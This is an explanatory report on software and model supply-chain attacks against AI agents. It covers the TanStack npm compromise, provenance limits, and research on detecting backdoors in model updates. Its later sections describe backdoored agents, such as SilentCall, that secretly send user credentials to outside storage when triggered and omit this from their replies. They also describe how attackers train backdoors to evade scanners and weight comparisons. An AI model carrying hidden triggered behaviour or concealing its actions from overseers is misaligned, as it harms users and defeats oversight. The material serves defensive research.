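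TanStack's *Postmortem* describes how an attacker published through this system on May 11, 2026, without stealing anyone's password:

1. The attacker proposed a code change from a copy of TanStack's repository. An automatic job that measures the size of the code ran the proposed code before anyone had reviewed it.
2. At 11:29 UTC, that job saved files the attacker had tampered with to a cache that the release job also used. Two minutes later, the attacker emptied the proposal and closed it.
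3. Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated, honest change. This started the release job, which loaded the tampered files.
4. The attacker's code took the job's identity token and uploaded packages directly to npm.

The attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, in two batches at 19:20 and 19:26. TanStack's own publishing step never ran, because the tests before it had failed.

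The malicious versions stole cloud, GitHub and npm credentials. They also published infected versions of any other packages the victim maintained. SLSA puts the total at more than 170 packages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* lists two that agent developers use: version 2.4.6 of mistralai, the Python library for calling Mistral AI's models, and version 0.10.1 of guardrails-ai, which checks a model's inputs and outputs. The security company Wiz attributed the campaign to TeamPCP, the group that investigators linked to the March attack on LiteLLM.

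Outside researchers noticed the attack before TanStack did. TanStack says the first report came within about 20 minutes, but its timeline puts the report at around 19:50, half an hour after the first batch. Kurmi (2026) credits an automated scanner at the security company StepSecurity with detecting the attack, in *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*. Because npm forbids deleting a package that others depend on, TanStack had to ask npm to remove most of the versions, which it says added hours of delay. TanStack's postmortem does not give the number of downloads.

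According to Tenable's *Mini Shai-Hulud*, the attack also breached large companies, including OpenAI and Mistral AI. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was another victim, though outside investigators found no sign that anyone had tampered with the code it delivers to users.

### Did the attacker defeat Level 3?

Every malicious TanStack package had a cryptographically valid attestation, and its contents were true:

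| Question | Answer in the attestation | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Which build system ran the job? | GitHub's hosted build system | Yes |
| Which repository did it use? | TanStack's official router repository | Yes |
| Which job was it? | The official release job, on the main branch | Yes |

The policy in the plugin example would therefore have accepted the packages.

StepSecurity reported that the packages carried valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestations. Tenable said this was the first such case and took it as proof that attackers can defeat controls on the build process. SLSA replied that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. Level 3 forbids one build run from tampering with a cache that another run uses, but GitHub's system had allowed this.

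SLSA has an interest in defending its own standard, but the text of the standard supports it on this point. Nobody has shown that the attack would work on a build system that meets Level 3. The distinction would have been little help to TanStack's users, however, because an operator who required Level 3 would have rejected every genuine version from the same build system along with the malicious ones.

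Both sides agree that the attestations failed to protect anyone because an attestation shows only which build process produced a file, not whether that process did what the project's developers intended. Once the attacker's code was running inside the real release job, an accurate record of that job looked normal.

Other attackers have since published with valid provenance. On June 1, more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages carried a program that stole credentials and spread itself. According to BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, the attacker used a maintainer's account to run a counterfeit release job from temporary branches, without touching the protected main branch. Checking the branch as well as the repository could have exposed those releases. Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) reports that in September the security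 company CloudSEK linked a further campaign to an npm package with valid provenance.

### Would SLSA's remedies have stopped the attack?

#### Isolated builds

A build system that kept the two jobs' caches separate would have stopped the attack at its second step. GitHub has since made this change for jobs that outsiders can start. According to its *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), these jobs lost write access to the main branch's shared cache in June. The rule seems to cover Cline's issue-sorting job. Jobs that run after a maintainer accepts a change can still write to the cache, so malicious code from a compromised component could still spread that way.

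GitHub projects can reach SLSA Level 3 by running their builds through a shared, centrally controlled job. According to SLSA, this moves trust to whoever controls that job. Level 3 also doesn't cover a malicious insider at the company that runs the build system.

#### Records of source review

SLSA's newer Source Track records how each change entered the source code, including who made it and whether the required review took place. This would not have helped at TanStack, because the attacker's change never became part of the main branch and the change that started the release was legitimate. Source records are better suited to an attack like the one on Amazon Q Developer, in which an outsider added an instruction to the official source code.

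#### Independent rebuilds

An independent group could build each release from the same source on its own machines. Its packages would have been clean because it would not have loaded TanStack's tampered cache. If TanStack's builds were reproducible, comparing the two sets of packages would also have exposed the malicious versions. But to be protected, users would have to download from the rebuilder or wait for the comparison, and the attacker needed only minutes.

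#### Alerts on failed runs

Both release jobs failed, but new packages appeared on npm while they were running. SLSA suggests an alert for this combination. The first job failed at 19:20:47, eight seconds after the first batch of packages reached npm and more than five minutes before the second. An immediate alert could have given the maintainers a chance to stop the second batch, and would have started the response about half an hour earlier.

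The alert would have worked only because the malicious code broke TanStack's tests, which TanStack admits was lucky. A more careful attacker would have let the job finish successfully, leaving no failed run to notice.

#### Approval of each release

TanStack also identified a weakness in trusted publishing: nobody reviews individual releases, so any code that runs inside the approved job can publish. The same month, GitHub (2026) introduced staged publishing, an optional feature that holds back a new npm version until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. With this enabled, the attacker's token would not have been enough to complete a release. A maintainer could still approve a malicious version by mistake, but 84 unexpected approval requests would have been hard to miss.

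### A repository name with a new owner

In October 2026, researchers at Bloom Security disclosed a flaw in trusted publishing. npm identified the approved repository by its name, not by the permanent number that GitHub gives each repository and includes in the identity token. If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, someone else could register the old name and publish the package. The flaw resembles the one described earlier involving abandoned account names on Hugging Face.

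*npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Bloom found more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over a million combined downloads a month. Bloom tested the whole attack on a package of its own. The release had a valid attestation that named the attacker's repository. Because that repository had the same name as the old one, a policy that checked only the name would have accepted the release.

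The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that npm ignored the permanent number only until the first successful release from the approved repository. The flaw therefore exposed only packages whose maintainers had set up trusted publishing but had not yet used it from that repository. An operator who compared a hijacked release with earlier ones would have seen a change in provenance, but might have assumed the project had adopted better security.

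Bloom reported the flaw on June 6, and GitHub, which owns npm, announced a fix on October 2. A new trusted-publishing arrangement now expires after 48 hours unless the project publishes a release through it. That first release ties the arrangement to the repository's permanent identity. Bloom does not know whether anyone exploited the flaw before the fix.

Coding agents may increase the number of people such a flaw affects. Bloom estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on a developer's. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that Bloom blocked one customer's agent from installing a package that was vulnerable to takeover, though Bloom does not appear to have found malware in it.

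### What provenance means for a model

A training run can have an attestation much like a software build. It would identify the code, data and starting weights that went in and the hash of the weights that came out. The invented company's downloaded model has a longer history, though, and each stage needs its own record:

| Stage | What the record would identify | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
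| Training data | Every document, its source and how the developer filtered it | Whether any document is poisoned |
| Training code | The program, its settings and the random numbers it used | Whether the resulting model behaves safely |
| Base model | The exact weights that a later developer started from | Whether those weights already had a backdoor |
| Fine-tuning | The added examples, the rewards and any adapter | What the model learned from them |
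| Conversion | The original weights, the tool and its settings | Whether the original was safe |

The right-hand column shows the main difference from software. Even someone who knows exactly which trillions of words went into a model can't read them all, the way they could read a program's source code, and would have trouble predicting their effect.

If a developer finds that a dataset was poisoned, good provenance records still help by showing which releases used it and which version was the last clean one.

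#### AI bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a list of a product's components. An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets. The two main formats are CycloneDX, which has covered machine-learning models since 2023, and SPDX, which added sections on AI and datasets in 2024. Publishers can use them to list a model's architecture, training data, base model and known limitations.

With provenance records, an operator could quickly find every agent that depends on a withdrawn model. But the records are accurate only if the people who write them are honest and well informed. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model may not know what that model was trained on, and an attacker can leave the poisoned dataset out of the record.

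Sharif (2026) objects in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* that these formats describe a model's history without any cryptographic verification. This is slightly overstated, because a publisher can sign a CycloneDX document.

#### A chain of signed records

Sharif's proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force describes a chain of signed records that starts with the training data and ends with the model's signed answers. The developer would sign one record for the training data, one for the weights, one for any quantized copy and one for each server that runs the model. Each record would contain the hash of the previous one, so an auditor could trace an answer back to a particular set of training data.

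For the training data, the developer would hash every document and then repeatedly combine the hashes in pairs until one remained. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets the developer prove that a particular document was in the dataset without revealing the rest. In Sharif's example of 15 million documents, the proof needs only about 24 hashes, because 2^24 is about 16.8 million. Proving that a document was absent is harder and generally requires access to the whole list of hashes.

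Much of the chain would still consist of the developer's own claims. In the sample record for training data, the number of suspicious documents found by screening is zero, but a signature on the record does not show that the screening worked.

The proposal also limits how much quantization may change each layer of a model. Unusually large changes could reveal tampering during the conversion. But an attacker could prepare the original weights so that normal rounding activates the harmful behaviour, and the changes would look normal. The chain has no separate record for a base model or for fine-tuning, a common way for third parties to change a model. The March 2026 version was a first draft with no official standing and an expiry date of October 2.

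### Can an outsider verify the training?

Repeating the training and comparing the weights would be the most direct check of a training record, but for a large model it is rarely practical. Developers usually keep their data secret, and the computing costs too much. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token of data. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

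- The training takes 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion operations, or about 6.3 × 10^24.
- A processor that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 4.4 million hours.
- At $2 an hour, one repetition would cost almost $9 million.

Even someone who paid for this might get different weights, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, a computer that keeps only three digits would round 100 plus 0.4 back to 100, and adding another 0.4 would give 100 again. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 100.8, which rounds to 101. Graphics processors can add numbers in different orders from one run or chip to the next, and the differences grow over many training steps. A mismatch would therefore not prove that anyone had tampered with the model.

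In 2024, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh had the trainer compute with extra precision and record how it rounded certain values, so that an auditor with a different chip could round them the same way. They exactly reproduced the training of GPT-2, a small language model with 117 million parameters, on three types of graphics processor, but the auditor still had to repeat the computation.

An auditor can save money by repeating only parts of the training. In proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the trainer saves copies of the model during training, and the auditor recomputes selected stretches between them. Later researchers found ways to forge such records, partly by exploiting the tolerance auditors must allow for rounding. Random checks can also miss a brief intervention. If the auditor repeats 10 of 1,000 stretches and the attacker tampered with one, the chance of checking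 the altered one is 1%.

A zero-knowledge proof lets an auditor verify the training without repeating it. The trainer produces a short mathematical proof that the computation was correct, without revealing the data or weights. Abbaszadeh and colleagues built such a system in 2024 and tested it on an image classifier with 10 million parameters. An auditor could check the proof in 130 milliseconds, but producing it took about 15 minutes for every training step. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps would take nearly three years, even for a model thousands of times smaller than the one in the cost example.

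Like an exact rebuild, none of these methods would reveal that the declared data was poisoned.

Training an adapter or converting a model's weights takes far less computing than training the base model, so these later changes are much easier to check. If a publisher released the data and exact settings, others could realistically repeat the work. Repeating it would expose harmful training that the publisher had concealed, but would not check the base model.

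### Hardware attestation of a hosted model

Hardware attestation can give the customer of a hosted model some evidence of what the vendor's server is running. It relies on a secret key that the manufacturer builds into a chip, and generally works as follows:

1. When the server starts, the chip records hashes of the software that loads.
2. The customer's program sends the server a random number.
3. The chip signs the hashes together with the random number, so the server can't reuse an old answer.
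4. The customer's program checks the chip's signature and compares the hashes with a list of approved software.
5. If they match, it encrypts the request so that only the checked system can read it.

The hashes cover the model's weights only if the system includes them in the measurement, or if the measured software will not load any others. In Sharif's proposal, each server's record has a field for this kind of evidence, which would connect the running model to its training history.

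Apple uses hardware attestation in Private Cloud Compute, a service it announced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple lists every production version of the server software in a public log from which it can't remove entries without detection. A user's device sends a request only to servers that can prove they run a version in the log. Apple also lets researchers download the software and run it on their own computers with demonstration models.

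This makes a secret update for one targeted user much harder, because the altered software would have to appear in the public log. It does not stop Apple from publishing a harmful version and hoping nobody notices. Users also have to trust Apple's chips, since Apple designs the servers, the log and the devices that check the servers.

Attestation can also fail if someone has physical access to the server. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to observe the memory of servers with recent Intel processors. They extracted attestation keys, used them to fake attestation evidence, and showed that this could also undermine the protections on NVIDIA's AI processors. A remote hacker could not do this, but an employee of the company that houses the servers might, and that company may be the one the customer wants to check.

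For the invented company, an attested version of its hosted model would still be clearly better than a name and the vendor's promise. If the measurement covered the weights, the company could detect even a small change to them, including one that affected the model's answers too rarely for tests to reveal. But it could not tell from a new hash whether the vendor had fixed a fault or added a backdoor.

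## Can hidden behaviour be found in a new model version before it is deployed?

An operator who receives a new version of a model usually still has the old one. Unlike someone who downloads an unfamiliar model, the operator can run both versions on the same tasks, compare their files and concentrate on the differences. The comparison helps only if the old version was clean, because a backdoor present in both would not show up as a difference.

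The invented company has the weights for both versions of its small downloaded model, so it can try every kind of comparison. For its hosted model, it can only compare how the models behind two IDs behave, and only until the vendor retires the older one.

### Testing both versions in the real harness

The most direct test is to give the old and new versions the same few thousand tasks in a copy of the company's harness, with the same tools, skills and settings but fake credentials. The harness records every tool call. A tester then examines the calls only the new version makes, especially any that contact an unfamiliar address or read a file the task doesn't need.

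Testing a new model version in a plain chat window would miss a trigger like the shell tool in Haryati and Zychlinski's experiment. Matsuoka lists triggers that depend on even more of the real setting, such as the name of a particular connector, the content of a document that a tool returns, or information that builds up over several turns.

#### The SilentCall experiment

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built the date-triggered backdoor mentioned earlier. They generated about 9,000 conversations in which an agent does programming tasks, and made two copies of each. One copy gave a year before 2026 and contained only the correct tool calls. The other gave the year as 2026 and added a command that sent the user's credentials to outside storage. They trained two small open models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on both sets of copies.

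The trained models made the extra call almost every time the date was in 2026, and in at most 0.6% of 1,000 requests with earlier dates. At the standard setting, their replies never mentioned the extra call. An untrained model that had the same call in its history mentioned it in over 90% of its replies, so the trained models must have learned to omit it from their training examples, in which the replies described only the legitimate work. A tester who reads an agent's replies but not its tool calls would miss the extra call even when testing with a 2026 date.

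Standard benchmarks did little to reveal the backdoors. On 18 of them, the poisoned versions of the larger model averaged within 0.6 percentage points of the original. The poisoned versions of the smaller model scored about 6 points lower than its original, which might have worried a tester but would not have indicated a backdoor.

Two of the checks that caught SilentCall suit a trial run. The first is a monitor that inspects each tool call before the harness carries it out. A small, fast classifier rates the call, and if it rates the call critical, a language model reads the conversation and checks whether the user's request justifies it. In a test on about 10,000 tool calls taken from the training conversations, the monitor caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones. At that rate, a trial with 5,000 legitimate calls would leave about 87 to check by hand, which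 is manageable. However, all the malicious calls contained the same command, so the result is weak evidence that the monitor would catch others. The monitor also can't catch the hidden behaviour unless the trigger occurs during the trial.

The second check is to run the model at a very high temperature, which doesn't require knowing the trigger. The model then chooses its words much more randomly, and the backdoor sometimes activates by accident. At a temperature of 2.0, the poisoned models produced the malicious call in 2% to 4% of ordinary requests, while models trained only on the clean conversations never produced it in 12,000 trials. An operator would not know which command to look for, as Pallakonda and colleagues did, and both versions would also produce plenty of nonsense at this temperature. But an odd command that appeared 20 to 40 times in 1,000 requests to the new version and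 never in the old one would stand out.

Otherwise, the tester has to vary the conditions and hope to hit the trigger. Twelve dates, ten sets of tools, twenty kinds of task and five groups of users make 12,000 combinations, and testing them all would still miss a trigger such as a customer's name. Pallakonda and colleagues call for stress tests that vary the context, tools and temperature, and that test more intensively wherever the model's behaviour starts to shift. They consider how to build such a test an open question.

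### Comparing the internals of two versions

A tester with both sets of weights can look for traces of a behaviour without making it happen. Researchers call this model diffing. One approach compares activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this in three steps:

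1. They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 samples of unrelated text and recorded the activations at the first five tokens.
2. They subtracted the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the result.
3. They translated the average difference into related words. They also added it, magnified, to the fine-tuned model's activations as it wrote, which exaggerated whatever the training had changed.

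One experiment tested 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, each trained on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking. An AI auditor that received the method's results and could ask the models five questions identified the broad aim of the training in 91% of them. An auditor without the results identified it in only 39%, even with 50 questions. However, these behaviours did not depend on a secret trigger, so the experiment does not measure how well the method finds backdoors.

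Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, did test backdoors, and their best method compared weights. For each matrix through which a layer adds information to the model's internal state, the method takes the difference between versions and splits it into simple parts:

ΔW = W_new − W_old = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each part, v is a pattern that the matrix responds to, u is the change the matrix makes to the internal state when that pattern occurs, and σ is the strength of the effect. The method takes the four strongest parts of each matrix and estimates which words each u makes more or less likely in the model's output. The result is a ranking of about 72,500 words and word fragments.

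The researchers planted five kinds of backdoor in a model with 4 billion parameters. They trained one kind in two ways, which gave six test models, and made an evasive variant of each, for 12 in total. For 11 of them, a word that described the hidden behaviour was among the first ten on the list. One backdoor, for example, made the model bring up whales in 94% of answers when the trigger was present and in none when it was absent. "Whale" came first on its list, followed by words such as "the" and "for", so a tester who knew nothing about the backdoor would probably have noticed it.

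Other lists were easier to misread. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests it normally refused, and words associated with refusal ranked high. But they ranked about as high in a control model trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, to refuse every harmful request. The list therefore showed that the training had affected refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off.

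### When a legitimate update changes everything at once

In these experiments, the training added little besides the backdoor or narrow subject. A real update may also bring new knowledge, skills and style, and Minder and colleagues found that such broad training leaves few or no readable traces. When they mixed the narrow training data with an equal amount of unrelated text, their AI auditors generally could no longer identify the narrow data's subject.

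The order of training also matters. When the narrow training came after the model's general chat training, its traces were still readable even when the comparison covered both stages. An attacker who fine-tunes a finished model may therefore leave clearer traces than one who spreads poisoned examples through a developer's main training data.

To isolate the effect of the poisoned conversations, Pallakonda and colleagues compared each SilentCall model with a clean twin trained in the same way but without them. By one statistical measure, the poisoned model's weights had moved 2.2 times as far from the original as the twin's at the smaller model size, and about 1.5 times as far at the larger. A registry or vendor could train such a twin if it knew the training recipe, but few operators could. The researchers also knew which half of the data to leave out, whereas a real investigator would have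 to find clean data to replace it.

A more practical approach is to teach a trusted model the ordinary part of the update. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a trusted model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 harmless prompts. They then ran both on a separate set of prompts and scored each prompt x by the remaining difference, added up over all layers l:

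s(x) = Σ_l ‖h_l(trusted, x) − h_l(suspect, x)‖

Here h_l is the activation at layer l. The trusted model learns how the suspect handles normal requests but has no examples of the hidden behaviour to copy, so prompts near the trigger should get the highest scores. The trusted model can come from a different family. This helps when a new version has a different design, because its weights can't be compared with the old ones by subtraction. If the design is unchanged, the operator could start with the previous version as the trusted model.

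The researchers tested the method on eight models with backdoors, using 518 groups of prompts. They rated how well the ten highest-scoring groups matched the trigger or behaviour, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The ratings ranged from 0.30 to 0.80, compared with about 0.02 or less for a random order. The method helps decide where to look, but it needs prompts close to the trigger. The researchers deliberately included a few such groups, arguing that any large collection would contain similar ones. A new, harmless skill that the training prompts didn't cover would presumably score high too, so a person still has to judge the results.

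### Scanners that search for the trigger

A scanner tries to find the trigger itself, without an earlier version for comparison. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe the scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue the text, using 510 different settings. The output often resembles the training data, especially the poisoned examples.
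2. It collects pieces of text that recur in the output.
3. It scores these pieces for three signs of a trigger: the model processes the piece almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its normal answer becomes less likely.
4. It adds each of the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

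The researchers tested models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence and 5 of 6 that made it write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. A registry that scanned millions of models would need a much more precise estimate of the false alarm rate.

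The scanner often doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it may be enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. The fourth step does require some knowledge of the hidden behaviour, although Bullwinkel and colleagues emphasise that the scanner needs none. They used one measure for repeated sentences and another for insecure code. To find something like SilentCall, the scanner would need a further measure that compares tool calls.

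Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that its scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed responses and can't examine a model available only through a vendor's service. Microsoft recommends using it as part of a wider defence. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorised examples in a backdoor they had trained, so the scanner's first step may not always produce enough to work with.

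#### A larger test without a clean reference

For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their tester has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean version of the model. The simplest search was the most successful. It tried about 24,000 words and word fragments one at a time and ranked them by how often they produced the harmful behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 test cases and in the top three in 17. More sophisticated searches, which adjusted a string step by step to make the behaviour more likely, never found the trigger.

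Half is probably more than a real search would achieve, because the researchers had added the planted trigger to the list of candidates, and a real tester might not think of an attacker's phrase. But some models also react to phrases related to their trigger, which would give a searcher more chances. For example, a model trained to react to various names for Joe Biden also reacted to Donald Trump and Barack Obama.

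Many strings that produced harmful behaviour were ordinary jailbreaks, inputs that defeat a model's safety training without a backdoor. In one model that labelled messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random candidates produced the wrong label, so the trigger's top ranking was uninformative. Hughes and colleagues could remove most of the false positives with a further measurement of the model's internals, but no method found every backdoor.

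Another suggested check is to investigate unusual results on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, because some backdoors shifted the score by up to 10%. But the larger SilentCall model scored within 0.3 points of its clean counterpart, so a normal score is only weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

### Audits by people and AI systems

An auditor can combine all these methods and follow up anything suspicious. Success depends heavily on how much access the auditor has to the model and its training data. In the exercise by Marks and colleagues described earlier, the only team that failed had neither the weights nor the training data. The AI auditors in Minder and colleagues' experiment also did much better with access to the model's internals. The invented company would have partial access, with the weights of its downloaded model but not the training data.

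Auditors who suspect a particular harmful action can work backwards to find what might trigger it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this for triggers based on meaning, such as a certain year, by searching for changes inside the model that make it take the action. They recovered the triggers of simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Asking the model directly is unreliable. Haryati and Zychlinski asked their altered model about its behaviour ten times, and it never disclosed the theft. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model further so that it can describe its own trigger, but the audit then depends on that extra training.

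Exercises in which someone has planted a hidden behaviour may also make auditors look more effective than they would be in practice, because the participants have good reason to keep looking. An operator who examines routine updates will nearly always find nothing, and will be tempted to stop early.

### Attackers who know the test

Attackers can run a published detection method on their own model and keep training until the model passes. Petrowitsch and colleagues made evasive versions of their backdoors by penalising the model during training whenever it gave telltale words more than a tiny probability without the trigger. This defeated methods that compare the old and new model versions on ordinary text. In the whale example, comparing predicted next words ranked "whale" first for the original backdoor, but for the evasive one the highest-ranked whale-related word was 8,582nd. Comparing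 the weights still ranked a whale-related word first.

A different trick defeats the comparison of weights. The attacker rearranges the model's internal units and their connections, so that the model behaves exactly as before but almost every part of the affected matrices looks different. Comparing activations and predicted words still works, because the model's calculations are essentially the same. No single method Petrowitsch and colleagues tested withstood both tricks. Using several methods would force the attacker to combine tricks, and a thorough rearrangement would look strange in an update that the publisher described as minor.

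Making a backdoor harder to detect can also weaken it. Hughes and colleagues trained backdoored models to match the original's activations and output on clean prompts. Backdoors that made answers negative mostly survived in the smaller models, with an average success rate of 68%. Those that switched off refusals succeeded only about 9% of the time, compared with 39% without the extra training. The largest model they tried, with 8 billion parameters, lost much of its general ability. Petrowitsch and colleagues penalised only a few words, which may explain why their evasive backdoors worked better.

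Haselhorst and colleagues tried a similar attack on their own method and could not hide the backdoor without weakening it. They tried only one strategy, and a determined attacker would try others. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore partial triggers, which would remove one of their scanner's advantages. A registry could make it harder for attackers to prepare for its tests by keeping some of them secret.

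### What a clean result means

The methods differ in what they require and in how much their results show:

| Method | What the tester needs | Size of models tested | Result with backdoors | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor for tool calls (Pallakonda and colleagues) | The agent's tool calls, with the trigger present | No model; 10,007 tool calls from the training conversations | Caught every use of one command | 1.73% of legitimate calls |
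| High-temperature test (Pallakonda and colleagues) | The weights and a way to recognise a harmful call | 4 and 8 billion parameters | Command appeared in 2–4% of ordinary requests | None in 12,000 trials |
| Comparison of weights (Petrowitsch and colleagues) | Both versions' weights, with the same design | 4 billion | Telltale word in the top ten in 11 of 12 models | Refusal words also ranked high in a clean control |
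| Microsoft's scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | The new version's weights | 270 million to 14 billion | Found 41 of 47 | None in 13 clean models |
| Search through a word list (Hughes and colleagues) | The weights and a suspected behaviour | 1 to 70 billion | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases | Many, in models that are easy to jailbreak |

All these results come from backdoors that researchers planted, mostly in models far smaller than the leading ones. Nobody has confirmed a learned backdoor in the weights of a released model, so detection rates can't be measured on real cases. A backdoor planted by an attacker who has studied the scanners may be much harder to detect than the ones in the researchers' test models.

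How much a clean scan lowers the chance of a backdoor depends heavily on the scanner's detection rate, which is unknown. Suppose one update in 1,000 contains a backdoor. If the scanner finds 88% of backdoors, an update that passes has about a 1 in 8,300 chance of containing one. If the attacker has trained against the scanner and the scanner finds only 10%, the chance is about 1 in 1,100, hardly lower than before the scan.

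An update that the scanner flags may still be clean. Suppose one update in 1,000 contains a backdoor, and the scanner finds 88% of backdoors but wrongly flags 1% of clean updates. In 1,000 updates, it will raise about ten false alarms and roughly one real one. An operator should therefore hold a flagged update and investigate before concluding that it is an attack.

A clean result shows that the new version behaved acceptably with the tools, dates and tasks in the trial, and that it probably doesn't have a backdoor of the kinds the tests are good at finding. The version could still have a backdoor, because some are provably undetectable in specially constructed models, and even an ordinary one may depend on a condition that nobody thought to test. The result also applies only to the exact files and harness in the trial, so the operator needs to repeat at least some of the tests before using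 a new quantized copy, chat template or tool.

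## Do waiting periods and staged rollouts stop a malicious update?

Tests may miss a harmful change, but an operator can still limit how soon or how widely a new version runs. With a waiting period, also called a dependency cooldown, the operator installs a release only after it has been public for a set time. In a staged rollout, the operator installs the release on a few systems first, then on more if nothing goes wrong.

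A waiting period helps only if someone else finds the problem before it ends, while a staged rollout relies on the operator noticing something wrong on the first systems it updates. Waiting would have stopped most of the malicious packages described so far, because someone reported them within hours. Waiting does much less against harmful skills, and neither control is likely to stop a backdoor with a rare trigger.

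### How a waiting period works

A package tool normally gets a list of available versions from the registry and picks the newest suitable one. With a waiting period, it also checks when each version was uploaded and skips any that are too recent. Suppose the invented company waits three days, and a library's version 1.8 is six days old and its version 1.9 is one day old. The tool installs 1.8. If the registry removes 1.9 the next day, the company never receives it.

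PyPI's guidance uses a three-day wait as its example and recommends setting the wait for the whole machine, so that it also covers packages someone installs by hand. Most major package tools for JavaScript and Python now offer such a setting, according to the survey *Package managers need to cool down* (2026). The JavaScript tool pnpm waits one day by default, while the security company Snyk holds back its automatic upgrades for 21 days and doesn't let users change this.

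Few projects used waiting periods when they were optional. In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates. By the end of April 2026, only 135 (9%) had adopted a waiting period, usually of seven days. Of 75 adoptions made purely for security, 43 followed a warning from an automated checker. One project had misspelled the setting, so its waiting period had no effect.

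In July, GitHub made a three-day wait the default (*Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). This probably protects many more projects than the optional setting did, since most developers seem to have adopted a wait only when a tool prompted them.

### What agent harnesses and plugin stores offer

Waiting periods for agents are less consistent:

| What updates | Waiting period | On by default? | What escapes it |
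|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | "Stable" channel, about a week behind | No | Plugins, which update separately |
| OpenClaw | Built-in delay that differs between machines | Only after the operator turns on automatic updates | Updates that someone starts by hand |
| Extensions for Visual Studio Code | Two hours, adjustable | Yes | New installs, manual updates, and extensions from Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI |
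| Extensions for Cursor | Any number of hours | No | No exceptions listed |
| Plugins for Cursor | Manual review, with no fixed length | Yes | Anything the reviewers miss |

Claude Code's stable channel has the longest wait in the table, but Anthropic notes that a new model may need a newer version of the program than this channel provides. That gives programmers who want the model a reason to leave the channel. Anthropic also lets the owner of a plugin marketplace pin each plugin to an exact commit, so a company with its own marketplace can create a waiting period by manually updating each pin only once the new version is a week old.

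The two-hour delay in Visual Studio Code matters for agents because many coding agents, including Amazon Q Developer and Cline, come as extensions. InfoQ (2026) reports that the delay began on June 3, 2026, and calls the exemption for trusted publishers strange. The three exempt companies all make coding agents. *Dependency cooldowns* (Schneider, 2026) points out that attackers had published malicious versions of an official Microsoft package on PyPI two weeks earlier. A well-known publisher is no less likely to have a password stolen, and its releases reach more people.

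In Cursor, a team's administrator can set a waiting period for extensions, and programmers can't shorten it, according to Cursor's *Extensions*. Plugins instead go through the manual review described earlier. Users' machines then install each approved update automatically, according to a reply in *Plugin Update & Version Management* on the company's forum.

### How long malicious releases stay available

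GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* justifies the three-day default with a review of 21 widely reported attacks between 2018 and 2026, and concludes that waiting could have blocked most of the malicious releases. In one attack in September 2025, harmful versions of about a dozen npm packages, with more than 2 billion combined weekly downloads, stayed up for roughly two hours. *Package managers need to cool down* cites William Woodruff, an early advocate of waiting periods, who reviewed ten attacks and found that eight lasted less than a week.

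A one-day wait would have stopped the malicious releases of Cline, LiteLLM and agent-framework, which were all available for less than nine hours. A two-hour wait would have been too short for some of them, and for telnyx, a Python package that attackers compromised in the same campaign as LiteLLM and that stayed up for 3 hours and 42 minutes. But two hours would have been enough to stop the attack on Nx Console, an extension with over 2.2 million installs. According to Schneider, the malicious version was available for only 18 minutes in May 2026, yet the attackers went on to copy about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories.

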